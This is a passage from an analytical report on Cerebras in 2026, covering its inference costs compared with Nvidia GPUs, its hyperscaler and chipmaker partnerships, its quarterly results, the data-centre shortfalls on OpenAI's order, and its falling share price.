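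New GPUs also help, especially at high speeds. Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300 rack had 20 times the throughput of its older H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, and 100 times at 120 tokens. Any cost advantage Cerebras has at a given speed is likely to shrink with each new generation of Nvidia GPUs unless Cerebras improves its own chip as quickly.

For Cerebras, OpenAI's contract allows a rough estimate. OpenAI pays between $6.7 million and $8.9 million a year for each megawatt, and a WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts. The 25 wafers in the earlier example would therefore cost $4.2 million to $5.6 million a year, or about $480 to $640 an hour. One user at 750 tokens a second receives 2.7 million tokens in an hour. The cost of a million tokens then depends on how many people share the wafers:

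- With one user, it is about $180 to $235.
- With 25 users, it is about $7 to $9.

The second figure is far below the $40 OpenAI charged for a million output tokens in Fast mode. If the wafers were always busy, OpenAI could sell Ultrafast at the Fast price and still cover Cerebras's fees several times over, but with only a handful of users, it would lose money at that price.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The model's size is a guess. If the contract's megawatts include cooling, each megawatt covers fewer wafers and the cost goes up. The estimate also leaves out the data centre costs that OpenAI reimburses and the time the wafers spend reading prompts (prefill). Prefill time is one reason to have GPUs read the prompts instead, as in the joint system that Nvidia and Cerebras announced on 1 December. The companies say this system produces more tokens per megawatt.

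By the same arithmetic, a GPU server that serves one person is expensive per token. A server producing 340 tokens a second makes 1.2 million tokens an hour. To match $7 to $9 per million, its eight GPUs together could cost no more than about $9 to $12 an hour, which is very little for hardware of this kind. If OpenAI's software can serve eight users at nearly the same speed, as the simple example suggests it might, the server could cost about six times as much and still match the wafers' cost per token. The comparison therefore depends on batch size for both chips, and outsiders know neither OpenAI's batch size on GPUs nor how full its Cerebras machines are.

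Vercel lists Astra's output at $50 per million tokens in Standard mode and $100 in Fast mode, so developers pay double for 1.8 times the speed. These prices are a poor substitute for costs. Shan and colleagues take the success of such modes as proof that users will pay for faster tokens.

They think flexibility gives GPUs an advantage that cost per token does not capture. An operator can use the same GPUs for fast answers in the morning and cheap bulk work at night by changing the software. With dedicated machines, the operator has to guess the demand for speed when ordering. Guessing too high leaves expensive hardware idle, and guessing too low means turning away the best-paying customers. They still expect SRAM to keep the very top of the market, because software can bring a GPU closer to the limit set by its memory but cannot raise that limit.

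The argument is strongest for companies that have not yet ordered from Cerebras. OpenAI has already committed to 750 megawatts, so leaving a finished Cerebras machine idle would save it little beyond electricity. It therefore has good reason to keep using those machines even if GPUs turn out to be cheaper for the same work. OpenAI's decision on whether to buy the optional 1.25 gigawatts will be a better test of relative cost.

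## Customers and partners beyond OpenAI

The hyperscalers Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft signed agreements with Cerebras in 2026. AMD also became a partner, but in that deal Cerebras installs AMD's machines. No one published a price for any of the four deals.

| Company | Date in 2026 | What the agreement covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | preliminary in March, definitive in June | Cerebras systems in Amazon's data centres | first quarter of 2027 |
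| AMD | 23 July | AMD racks beside Cerebras systems in Cerebras's data centres | fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Oracle | 27 October | Cerebras systems in Oracle's data centres | 2027 |
| Microsoft | signed in October, disclosed on 12 November | not disclosed | revenue from the first quarter of 2027 |

### Amazon

In July 2025, before OpenAI had ordered anything from it, Cerebras listed its inference cloud on AWS Marketplace, where Amazon's cloud customers can buy other companies' products through their existing accounts (Cerebras, 2025). The listing gave Cerebras a sales channel but required very little of Amazon.

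The March 2026 agreement puts Cerebras's machines in Amazon's data centers. Amazon announced a joint system that combines them with its own Trainium AI chips. The companies had signed a definitive agreement by Cerebras's results call on 23 June, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In its results, Cerebras (2026) listed the Amazon partnership alongside the OpenAI contract but gave a value only for the OpenAI contract. In August, Cerebras (2026) said it expected the service to reach Amazon Bedrock, through which developers pay to use hosted models, in the first quarter of 2027.

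Amazon also received a warrant for about 2.7 million Cerebras shares at $100 each, much less generous terms than OpenAI's, which pays practically nothing for its warrant shares. At the May offer price of $185, Amazon could have gained about $230 million by exercising the whole warrant, assuming it had earned all the shares. It would have gained nothing by exercising the warrant on 30 November, when the shares closed just under $100, judging by the prices in Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

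### Two kinds of chip for one request

Amazon's joint system uses disaggregated inference, which means running prefill on one kind of chip and decode on another. A request goes through four steps:

1. A Trainium server, which holds the model's weights in HBM, reads the whole prompt at once.
2. As it reads, it calculates the prompt's key-value cache.
3. The server sends the cache over a network to the Cerebras system, which holds its own copy of the weights in SRAM. If the model is spread over several wafers, each wafer needs only the cache for its own layers.
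4. The wafers write the answer token by token and add each new token to the cache.

An agent repeats these steps many times. After each answer it may run a test or open a file, and the model must read the result before continuing. If the Trainium server has kept its copy of the cache, it needs to read only the new text.

Prefill and decode suit different chips because they use memory differently. With one-byte weights, decode for one user does only about two arithmetic operations per byte read, while prefill of a 10,000-token prompt does about 20,000. Very fast memory, the wafer's main advantage, therefore hardly helps with prefill. Trainium's memory is slower but holds more. Amazon also designs the chip itself, so using it presumably costs Amazon less than buying the same computing capacity from Nvidia.

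In return, the operator has to store the model twice and move the cache between machines.

### How much data has to move

The cache for one token takes up:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. Heads are parallel parts of the attention calculation. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes a number, each token needs 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte. The table assumes that the cache enters through one CS-3, whose external links carry 150 GB a second, according to SemiAnalysis.

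| Length of prompt | Size of cache | Time to send it | Share of one wafer's SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | 2 milliseconds | 0.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 22 milliseconds | 7% |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 218 milliseconds | 74% |

The delay is tolerable because it comes once per request, before the first token of the answer, and the server can hide much of it by sending one layer's cache while it calculates the next.

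Memory is the harder problem. Moving prefill to another chip means the wafer doesn't have to process the prompt, but the cache still has to stay in the wafer's SRAM until the answer is finished. In the earlier example, a trillion-weight model on 25 wafers leaves 100 GB for caches. If each token took as much room as in Llama 3, that would hold about 300,000 tokens, enough for three users with 100,000 tokens each. Some newer models make the cache several times smaller, which allows more users.

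Nvidia's preferred design for the LPX largely avoids this problem by leaving the caches on the GPUs, but the GPUs and LPUs then have to exchange results for every token. In the Cerebras arrangement, the prompt's cache crosses the network once, so the two machines can be less tightly connected. This makes it much easier to pair the wafer with other companies' chips.

### AMD and the fivefold claim

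AMD announced a joint system with Cerebras on 23 July. Helios, a rack of AMD's GPUs, processes the prompts, and Cerebras's wafers generate the answers. According to AMD (2026), Cerebras plans to install Helios racks in its own data centres and offer the system first through its cloud. In August, Cerebras expected the system to be in production in the fourth quarter. The agreement could bring Cerebras more customers, but AMD itself is a supplier to Cerebras.

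AMD expects the combination to produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras machines working alone. The two companies based this figure on modelling they did in July with Kimi 2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The same power would serve more users, each at a similar speed to before. The figure includes no comparison with Nvidia. Cerebras also promised "the same 5x throughput benefits" on Amazon Bedrock, which uses a different prefill chip.

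A gain of that size is possible, but only for some kinds of work. If the wafers stop reading prompts and do nothing but decode, their output rises by:

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time previously spent on prompts)

Wafers that spent 80% of their time processing prompts would produce five times as many tokens if freed from that work. If prompts took only 20% of their time, they would produce 1.25 times as many. The fivefold increase therefore fits a coding agent that reads dozens of files to change a few lines, rather than a chatbot that writes a long answer to a short question.

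The condition for AMD's figure is stricter because it also counts the power used by the Helios racks. If processing prompts took 90% of the energy in the Cerebras-only system, decode would still need the other 10%. To cut the total to a fifth, the AMD racks would have to process the same prompts with 10% of the original energy, a ninth of what the wafers used for them. GPUs may be that much more efficient at prefill on this model, and the split may bring other savings, but AMD and Cerebras have not published the assumptions needed to check this.

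### CrowdStrike and other smaller customers

In its August results, Cerebras named several companies that use its cloud. Cognition and Lovable, which both make AI coding tools, had signed new agreements for capacity. Cerebras also named the payments company Block, the design software company Figma, the market research service AlphaSense and the drugmaker GSK. It again gave no amounts.

CrowdStrike stands out on the list because it uses fast inference for network security rather than for writing code or text. Cerebras says its chips let language models check a large portion of a company's network traffic "inline", meaning as it passes through. A model that took several seconds to judge each message would make the network unusable. If inline checking works at scale, it gives Cerebras a source of demand that doesn't depend on how much people will pay to wait less. Cerebras calls this a new segment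 of the security market, but Cerebras is selling the product, which has only just appeared.

### Oracle and Microsoft

Oracle announced on 27 October that it would offer services running on Cerebras computers in its data centres from 2027. Dina's *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (2026) notes that Oracle did not say how much hardware it would use. The partnership covers Oracle's Dedicated AI Clusters, among other services, and is aimed at AI laboratories, companies and developers who build interactive applications, according to ServerNews' *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras* (2026). Mahesh Thiagarajan, who runs Oracle's cloud business, said that "AI inference demands choice," and Oracle also announced deals with Nvidia and Intel at the same conference.

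Even a small share of Oracle's capital spending could be a large order for Cerebras. Oracle plans to spend $70 billion on capital projects in the year ending May 2027. One percent of that would be $700 million, more than Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

Even less is known about the Microsoft agreement. Feldman told analysts about it on 12 November and said the companies had signed it a month earlier. He expects revenue to "show up in quarter one of fiscal 2027" (January to March) (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026). He promised to give details in 2027 (ServerNews, *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras*, 2026).

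### A part in other companies' systems

In its partnerships with Amazon and AMD, Cerebras supplies only half of the system. On 1 December Nvidia became the third partner to supply the other half. Its GB300 NVL72 racks process the prompts and Cerebras's CS-3 systems generate the answers. Nvidia's Dynamo software assigns the work and a Cerebras program called KVPortal moves the cache, according to Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 'AI칩 경쟁사' 세레브라스와도 동맹*, adds that the companies are considering a high-speed link between their chips. They plan to offer the system on Cerebras's cloud by the end of the year and have begun installing it in customers' data centres. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) noted that they had named no customers and published no benchmarks or power figures.

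These partnerships change how Cerebras competes with Nvidia, because customers no longer have to choose between a wafer and a GPU. That removes one of the main obstacles to buying from a small supplier with unfamiliar software. Cerebras can also work with three makers of prefill chips, so it doesn't depend on any one of them.

But Cerebras gives up part of each sale. If the fivefold gain is real, a customer needs only a fifth as many wafers for the same traffic and spends some of the savings on another company's chips. Cerebras benefits only if cheaper fast inference attracts much more demand. Its partners also have alternatives for decode. Nvidia sells the LPX, and Amazon and AMD can run both stages on their own chips when customers don't need the highest speed.

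AMD took a greater risk than Nvidia. Nvidia paid about $20 billion for Groq's technology and engineers, while AMD "just partnered for it instead", as Amir (2026) put it in the headline of *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*. The partnership cost far less but left AMD without a fast-decode chip of its own, and just over four months later its partner signed with Nvidia as well.

### How large are these agreements?

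Dina reported that investors worried Cerebras was pursuing a small niche in a market where Nvidia's products bring in close to $100 billion a quarter. Wheatley thought the small rise in Cerebras's backlog, to about $26 billion at the end of September, did little to ease concerns that its new deals were small.

According to ServerNews, the backlog figure excludes Cerebras's agreements with Oracle and Microsoft, so it cannot be used to infer the size of either one.

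Cerebras added an estimated $2.1 billion of new contracts in the first nine months of 2026, about a tenth of the value of its OpenAI contract. The estimate adds the $1.5 billion growth in its backlog to its revenue of about $0.6 billion, assuming that all the revenue came out of the backlog and no customer cancelled anything. The total covers Amazon, Cognition, Lovable and all the other customers, as well as OpenAI's expansion of its agreement in the third quarter.

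Amazon could still become a large customer. If it pays for what Bedrock's users consume instead of committing to an amount, most of the revenue would not appear in the backlog beforehand. Cerebras names Amazon among the few customers its business depends on in the risks listed with its August results. The backlog does rule out a second firm commitment on the scale of OpenAI's before October.

### Did OpenAI bring in the others?

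All the hyperscaler agreements came after January, but this is weak evidence that the OpenAI deal led to them, because Amazon was already selling Cerebras's service in 2025. AMD invested in Cerebras in the February funding round, only weeks after the OpenAI announcement, so its interest may well have started before the announcement.

AMD also had its own reason to find a partner, because Nvidia had presented a rack for fast decode in March and AMD had nothing comparable. Shilov (2026), in *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*, likewise compares the partnership to Groq's technology. AMD would probably have looked for a partner even if OpenAI had bought nothing from Cerebras, though it might not have chosen Cerebras.

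The case that OpenAI brought in other customers is stronger for Oracle and Microsoft. Both signed after OpenAI had shown that one of its leading models could run on Cerebras's wafers, which answered the most serious technical doubt about them. But both companies, like Amazon, also sell computing power to OpenAI. If the three plan to use Cerebras's machines to serve OpenAI's models, OpenAI did bring them in, but they add less independent demand than three new customers would seem to. Neither Oracle's announcement nor Feldman's remarks on Microsoft settles whether that is the plan.

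Some customers may also be coming to Cerebras because GPUs are scarce. Feldman told analysts in November that "long lead times in GPUs and more expense creates opportunity for us", particularly in selling hardware. Those customers may leave when Nvidia can deliver faster.

OpenAI most clearly helped Cerebras by enabling it to fill large orders. Hyperscalers have little use for a chip they can buy only in small numbers. OpenAI's contract and loan supported Cerebras's manufacturing expansion, and the contract also helped the company sell shares at a price high enough to fund much more of that expansion. Cerebras said in August that its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold during 2026.

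The contract also makes it harder for Cerebras to serve other customers. Its exclusivity terms restrict sales to some of OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI has a claim on most of the data centre capacity that Cerebras can find. ServerNews reported that Cerebras did not have enough capacity in November for a full launch of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode. Amazon and Oracle avoid this shortage because they have their own data centres.

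## Results from June to November 2026: revenue, margins and late capacity

Cerebras reported quarterly results three times between its May share sale and the end of November 2026. Revenue grew year on year in every quarter, and by the third quarter a third of it came from OpenAI. But Cerebras could not open data centres fast enough to deliver OpenAI's order on time, and on 20 November its shares closed 73% below their first-day close.

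### Three quarters of results

| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 94% | 74% | 55% |
| Hardware revenue | $110.6 million | $54.1 million | $68.9 million |
| Cloud and other services revenue | $82.8 million | $126.0 million | $141.9 million |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million | $209.9 million | $230.9 million |
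| Growth on a year earlier | 92% | 103% | 70% |
| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | about 37% |
| Net loss | $14.0 million | $450.5 million | about $155 million |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | $25.0 billion | $25.4 billion | about $26 billion |

Core revenue is Cerebras's own adjusted measure. The third-quarter margin and net loss are estimates. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) gives a gross margin of 20%, evidently the reported figure, which implies a gross profit of about $42 million. Adding back $36.4 million of warrant cost and perhaps $6 million of staff share awards gives roughly $85 million, or 37% of core revenue, close to the bottom of the 38% to 40% range Cerebras forecast in August. The net loss is the reported 67 cents a share multiplied by about 230 million shares.

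Cloud services produced all of the growth. In the third quarter, cloud revenue was 265% higher than a year earlier and hardware revenue was 29% lower, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly growth in core cloud revenue slowed from $48 million in the second quarter to about $17 million in the third.

### From reported revenue to core revenue

Cerebras makes two adjustments to get from reported to core revenue. For the third quarter:

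$210.8 million − $16.4 million of pass-through costs + $36.4 million of warrant cost = about $230.9 million

The first adjustment, for data centre costs that customers reimburse, is easy to defend. In the second quarter, Cerebras recorded $14.5 million of pass-through revenue and $14.1 million of corresponding costs.

The second adjustment concerns the warrants that Cerebras gave to G42 and OpenAI. If a customer pays $100 for computing power and also receives shares worth $8, the supplier has in effect charged $92, and accounting rules require it to report $92 as revenue. The supplier still receives $100 in cash, but its existing shareholders bear the $8 because they now own a smaller part of the company.

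Cerebras spreads this discount over several years. It recorded a $365.8 million asset for the shares that OpenAI earned in January by making its loan, based on the shares' estimated value when the companies signed. Each time Cerebras records sales to OpenAI, it deducts a small part of that asset from revenue. These deductions will end in October 2031, according to Cerebras' first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Later changes in the share price do not affect them.

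The deduction rose from $2.1 million in the first quarter to $44.3 million in the second, which is why reported revenue fell while core revenue rose. More deductions are coming, because $1.13 billion of warrant assets remained on the balance sheet at the end of June and OpenAI will earn more shares as Cerebras delivers capacity.

Cerebras argues for leaving out the warrant cost because it involves no cash and depends on a share valuation. Both points are true, but the warrants are still a discount. Core revenue better measures how much computing power and hardware Cerebras supplied, while reported revenue better measures what it received for them.

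Mixing the two measures can make a good quarter look bad. Analysts expected third-quarter revenue of $214.7 million, which almost certainly meant core revenue, since Cerebras had forecast core revenue of $214 million to $216 million. Core revenue beat that expectation by 8%, but 24/7 Wall St. reported that revenue narrowly missed it. Similarly, Wheatley cautions that the loss of 67 cents per share isn't directly comparable with the 14-cent loss analysts expected. He describes the 67 cents as a loss before stock compensation, but the figure includes $155.1 million of that compensation.

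### Large losses and thinner margins

Going public caused most of Cerebras's $450.5 million loss in the second quarter. The company had promised employees shares that they would receive only if it went public, so when it did, it had to record the cost of years of these awards at once. Stock compensation rose from $9.6 million in the first quarter to $377 million in the second.

Excluding these awards, the warrant cost and some smaller items, Cerebras had an operating loss of $3.5 million in the first quarter and $33.6 million in the second. In the third, the adjusted loss was about $32 million, or 14% of core revenue, compared with the 23% to 25% Cerebras had forecast.

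In the second quarter, Cerebras temporarily leased back systems from its cloud customers to meet demand on its own cloud, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. This cut the gross margin by about five percentage points, nearly the whole fall from the first quarter. Cerebras was rapidly expanding its factories, but it lacked working data centres with power, and the leased systems were already installed in them.

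If that explanation is right, the margin should recover as Cerebras opens its own sites. In August the company said it expected the margin to improve in the fourth quarter and gave a long-term target of more than 60%. The core margin on cloud services was below that even before the leasebacks, at 53% in the first quarter, and fell to 42% in the second.

### Less dependent on Abu Dhabi, more on OpenAI

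| Share of reported revenue | 2025 | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | 62% | 63% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 11% | 7% |
| OpenAI | none under the new agreement | 9% | 34% |
| All others | 14% | 17% | 21% |

The third-quarter shares come from Cerebras's report for that quarter. The first-quarter report does not name the two largest customers, but "Customer A" is clearly MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university. Customer A owed 78% of Cerebras's unpaid bills at the end of 2025, the same share the prospectus gives for MBZUAI. "Customer B", a related party of Customer A, matches G42.

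The Gulf's share of revenue fell from 86% in 2025 to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because MBZUAI and G42 in Abu Dhabi bought less. Their combined spending fell from about $143 million in the first quarter to $95 million in the third. OpenAI's spending rose from $16.9 million to about $72 million over the same period, which more than offset the drop.

Cerebras's two largest customers supplied 86% of its revenue in 2025 and 72% in the third quarter of 2026. The share fell only modestly, but the two customers are now in different countries and have different reasons to buy, so a cut in the university's budget or new export restrictions on the Gulf would no longer threaten most of the company's income.

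Growth in spending by all the other customers is the best evidence of real diversification. Together they spent about $44 million in the third quarter, up from an average of $18 million a quarter in 2025. Feldman told analysts in August that Cerebras had signed six deals of more than $30 million in the second quarter. OpenAI's contract is hundreds of times larger than these.

OpenAI will therefore probably provide most of Cerebras's revenue soon. In November Cerebras forecast that its revenue would roughly triple in 2027, to about $2.85 billion. If every customer except OpenAI kept spending at its third-quarter rate, they would pay about $0.6 billion of that, and OpenAI would pay the rest, nearly 80%. Even if they doubled their spending, OpenAI's share would be over half. Cerebras had two large customers of similar size for a few quarters in 2026 only because the Gulf's orders were shrinking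 before most of OpenAI's capacity had arrived.

### Too few data centres

In January, Feldman said Cerebras had more than enough capacity for OpenAI's needs. By August, he was calling data centre space a bottleneck for the whole industry, including Cerebras. The company says it is short of buildings and power, not chips.

Zhitong Finance's account of the August call puts Cerebras's manufacturing capacity at four times its level in the first half of 2025. Cerebras uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is older than the 3-nanometre one and has more spare capacity. It also doesn't need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or the advanced packaging that joins HBM to a GPU, both of which were scarce. The wafer's design therefore seems to have protected Cerebras from the shortages that held back GPU makers, but a Cerebras machine still needs as much floor space, cooling and electricity as any other machine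 that draws 25 kilowatts.

By August Cerebras had secured more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity, counting both sites already running and those due by the end of 2027. The sites are in Canada, France, Finland, Norway and six places in the United States, including Dallas and Santa Clara. Feldman argued that inference can use many medium-sized sites because it doesn't need the gigawatt-scale campuses that companies build for training. This makes space easier to find, but Cerebras has to run building projects in many places at once. He admitted that the company had faced a steep learning curve at the end of 2025.

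Six hundred megawatts is less than the 750 megawatts OpenAI alone has ordered, and Feldman said that total was far from enough. Cerebras has until the end of 2028 to deliver OpenAI's full order, so it still has time to find the rest, but its other cloud customers need space too.

Far less capacity was running for OpenAI in the third quarter. The $72 million of revenue from OpenAI included pass-through costs and was reduced by warrant costs. If all the pass-through costs and all the warrant costs charged to cloud services relate to OpenAI, it paid about $75 million for computing power, an annual rate of $300 million. At the contract's average price of $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year, OpenAI was using roughly 34 to 45 megawatts, about 5% of what it had ordered.

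The fourth-quarter forecast suggests that little new data-centre capacity was about to open. Cerebras expected core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, well above the $271.2 million that analysts had forecast, but it expected cloud revenue to stay flat. That leaves $165 million to $185 million for hardware, about twice the third-quarter figure. Cerebras can sell machines despite the capacity shortage if customers install them in their own data centres, because those customers have to find the space and power. Since the expected growth was in hardware, November's higher forecast was not a sign of faster progress on OpenAI's order. In August Cerebras had expected new data centres to lift its fourth-quarter margins, but the flat cloud forecast suggests that those sites were behind schedule.

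### What happens when a tranche is late

OpenAI starts paying for a tranche only when Cerebras delivers it. If 100 megawatts arrive three months late, Cerebras earns about $170 million to $220 million less in that period. Most of that revenue is postponed rather than lost, because the tranche's term also starts on delivery. Cerebras may still have to pay rent while the site is unfinished.

According to Cerebras's third-quarter report, the contract also gives OpenAI service credits against its monthly fees once a tranche is more than 30 days late. After 90 days, either company can cancel the late capacity.

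The credits accrue from 1 October 2026, before any adjustment for excused delays. These are delays for which the contract does not hold Cerebras responsible, and they can reduce the credits or push back the dates. On the simplest reading, a tranche was due around the start of September, and the right to cancel it would have arisen around the end of November.

Cerebras said that less than 5% of OpenAI's commitment could be cancelled in 2026. That is less than 37.5 megawatts, worth up to $1 billion at the contract's average price. This would be a large loss for a company with annual revenue of less than $1 billion, but most of the order would remain.

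OpenAI has good reasons not to cancel. It had to limit access to Ultrafast on Cerebras because there were too few machines, and cancelling would leave it with even fewer. OpenAI would probably also lose the warrant shares tied to that capacity. If it waits, the credits reduce the price it pays. Cancelling becomes more attractive if Nvidia's hardware can do the same work for less, as it may already have done for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI could then use a missed date to leave part of a contract that would otherwise bind it into the 2030s.

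The greater danger to Cerebras is that the delays continue into 2027, when the tranches will have to be much larger. Larger tranches would increase the share of the order that OpenAI could cancel. If OpenAI ended the whole agreement, Cerebras might also have to repay the rest of its loan at once. It had enough money to do so at the end of June, when it owed $918 million on the loan and held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments.

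The loan also suggests when Cerebras expected capacity to arrive. By the end of June, Cerebras had repaid $86 million of it with computing power and other services instead of cash. The balance sheet lists $736 million of the remaining loan as due within a year. If Cerebras planned to repay that in the same way, it expected to bill OpenAI at least $736 million by the middle of 2027. At the third-quarter rate, it would bill well under half of that by then.

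### Can Cerebras deliver the backlog on time?

Cerebras raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue twice, from $855–865 million in June to $880–890 million in August and $940–960 million in November. Its short-term forecasts have been cautious, and core revenue exceeded them by 8% in the second quarter and 7% in the third.

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 together come to about $3.8 billion. At the end of 2025 Cerebras had expected to earn $3.7 billion from its backlog over those two years, so it appears to be on schedule. But the $3.8 billion also includes revenue from contracts signed since then. If the new contracts bring in a few hundred million dollars by the end of 2027, Cerebras is delivering the old ones slightly more slowly than it planned. (The comparison is rough, because the backlog includes some pass-through costs and core revenue does not.)

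Core revenue grew by about 10% a quarter in the second and third quarters of 2026. To reach $2.85 billion in 2027, starting from $320 million in the fourth quarter of 2026, it would have to grow by about 35% in every quarter of 2027 and exceed $1 billion in the last one.

That growth depends on how early in 2027 new data centres open. If customers other than OpenAI keep spending at their third-quarter rate, OpenAI would have to pay for an average of roughly 250 to 330 megawatts over the year, about seven times what it was using in the third quarter. The sites under contract have enough capacity for that, but many of them would have to open in the first half of the year. A data centre that opens in December 2027 counts towards the 600 megawatts but adds almost nothing to that year's revenue. Hardware sales could make up some of the difference if customers with their own space keep buying.

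Money is the other constraint. Cerebras raised $6.4 billion in its share sale, up from the original $5.55 billion, after the banks took up an option on another 4.5 million shares. It also has an $850 million credit line. In April it could use the first $250 million only for guarantees to data centre landlords and developers, who wanted assurance that a young company could pay its rent.

Filling 600 megawatts would take up to 24,000 machines. SemiAnalysis estimates that the parts for each machine cost $450,000, so the parts for 24,000 would cost $10.8 billion, more than all of Cerebras's cash. Cerebras will need fewer machines if the 600 megawatts includes cooling, and customers' fees will pay for some of them. Still, the estimate helps explain why Feldman told analysts in November that the company was evaluating its financing options. Spending on property and equipment had already risen from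 $132 million in the first quarter to $417 million in the second.

The backlog implies another large rise in revenue after 2027, to an average of $5.3 billion a year in 2028 and 2029. *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* (Kansal, 2026) gives analysts' consensus forecast as $19.7 billion by 2030. At the end of 2025, the backlog contained only $10.3 billion for 2030 and all later years combined. To reach the forecast, Cerebras would need large new orders, either from OpenAI, which has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, or from customers that have so far committed to little.

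### The share price from May to December

| Date in 2026 | Price | |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | $185 | offer price |
| 14 May | $311.07 | first close |
| Mid-November | $108.72 | after the third-quarter results |
| 20 November | $82.67 | |
| 30 November | just under $100 | |
| 1 December | about $119 | after a rise of more than 19% |

The shares began to fall within weeks of the listing. Kansal reports that they were 31% below their high by 18 June and mentions doubts about whether the wafer would stay efficient as AI models grew. A 31% fall from the first close would have left the shares at about $215, still above the offer price.

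With its first results in June, Cerebras forecast higher 2026 revenue than analysts expected, but warned that its core gross margin would drop to between 36% and 38% in the second quarter. Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Tumbles 9% After-Hours Following Mixed First-Quarter Print and Margin Warning* reported that the shares fell by more than 9% in after-hours trading. They fell again after the August results, although Cerebras had beaten its forecasts. In late September they dropped to their lowest price since the listing on the news that OpenAI was running newer models on Nvidia's GPUs.

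AI shares in general then fell. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). Cerebras's shares had fallen much further from their first close. A drop of a quarter would have left them at $233, more than twice their price on 30 November.

The timing also suggests that the market's fall explains only part of the decline in the shares. Earnings Feed's *CBRS* gives a range of $81.71 to $119.31 for the thirty days to 20 November. Even the top of that range was 62% below the first close, so the shares had lost most of their value by late October, before the wider market had stopped falling.

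The high starting price explains much of the fall in Cerebras's value. At the close of its first day of trading, the company was worth $66.9 billion, or 78 times the 2026 revenue it would forecast in June. By 20 November it was worth about $19 billion, or 20 times its latest forecast, which was higher than June's.

The fall after the November results is harder to blame on bad company news. The shares rose almost 18% in after-hours trading on 12 November, when Cerebras raised its forecast and disclosed the Microsoft deal. *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*, an InTickers report dated 15 November, gives a price of $108.72. Within a week the shares had fallen 24% from that price. Four insiders sold $9 million of shares on 18 November, but that is about 0.05% of the company and is weak evidence about its prospects. The fall is more likely due to the wider sell-off and the end that month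 of the last restrictions on sales by early holders.

At $82.67, the shares were worth less than the $89.02 that private investors had paid in February, before Cerebras had run any commercial OpenAI model. The price was almost the same as the $82.02 Cerebras had used to value OpenAI's warrant in December 2025. The shares had by then lost the whole gain that followed the announcement of the OpenAI deal.

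The share price recovered to nearly $100 by the end of the month. On 1 December, the day Cerebras and Nvidia announced their joint system, it rose more than 19% to about $119, still 36% below the offer price.

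## Cerebras, Nvidia and the inference chip market at the end of 2026

Nvidia announced on 17 November that its data centre business had revenue of $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. That was about 510 times Cerebras's revenue of $210.8 million in the three months to the end of September.

The revenue gap between Nvidia and Cerebras had widened despite the OpenAI contract. A year earlier, Nvidia's data centre revenue had been about 377 times Cerebras's revenue. Cerebras had grown by 55% since then, while Nvidia's data centre business had grown twice as fast. The gap had also widened when measured by Cerebras's core revenue, which leaves out the cost of customers' warrants. Nvidia's data centre revenue was 466 times that figure.

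Comparing quarterly revenue is slightly unfair to Cerebras, which earns much of its revenue as rent over several years. But even its whole backlog of $26.1 billion, some of it not due until the 2030s, is less than a quarter of what Nvidia's data centre business sold in that quarter.

Nvidia's total revenue rose by $19.6 billion from the previous quarter, close to the value of Cerebras's entire contract with OpenAI. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) notes that the next quarter has an extra week and that Nvidia's supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. Even if Nvidia's data centre revenue stayed at its current annual rate of $430 billion, Cerebras's forecast of $2.85 billion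 for 2027 would be only 0.7% of it.

### Nvidia's market share

Estimates of Nvidia's share run from 39% to about 90%, largely because they measure different things. *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026), an August Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives, gives the highest figure, roughly 90% of the market for accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations. The research firm IDC puts Nvidia's share of AI data centre chips near 81% for 2026, according to SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*. Measured in computing power instead of money, Nvidia's share is about 60%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).

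Prices probably explain much of the difference between those figures. Nvidia charges about $30,000 for a high-end accelerator, and its 75% profit margin is about 20 points higher than those of its nearest rivals. Google also runs many of its chips in its own data centres, so they add computing power but are not counted as sales.

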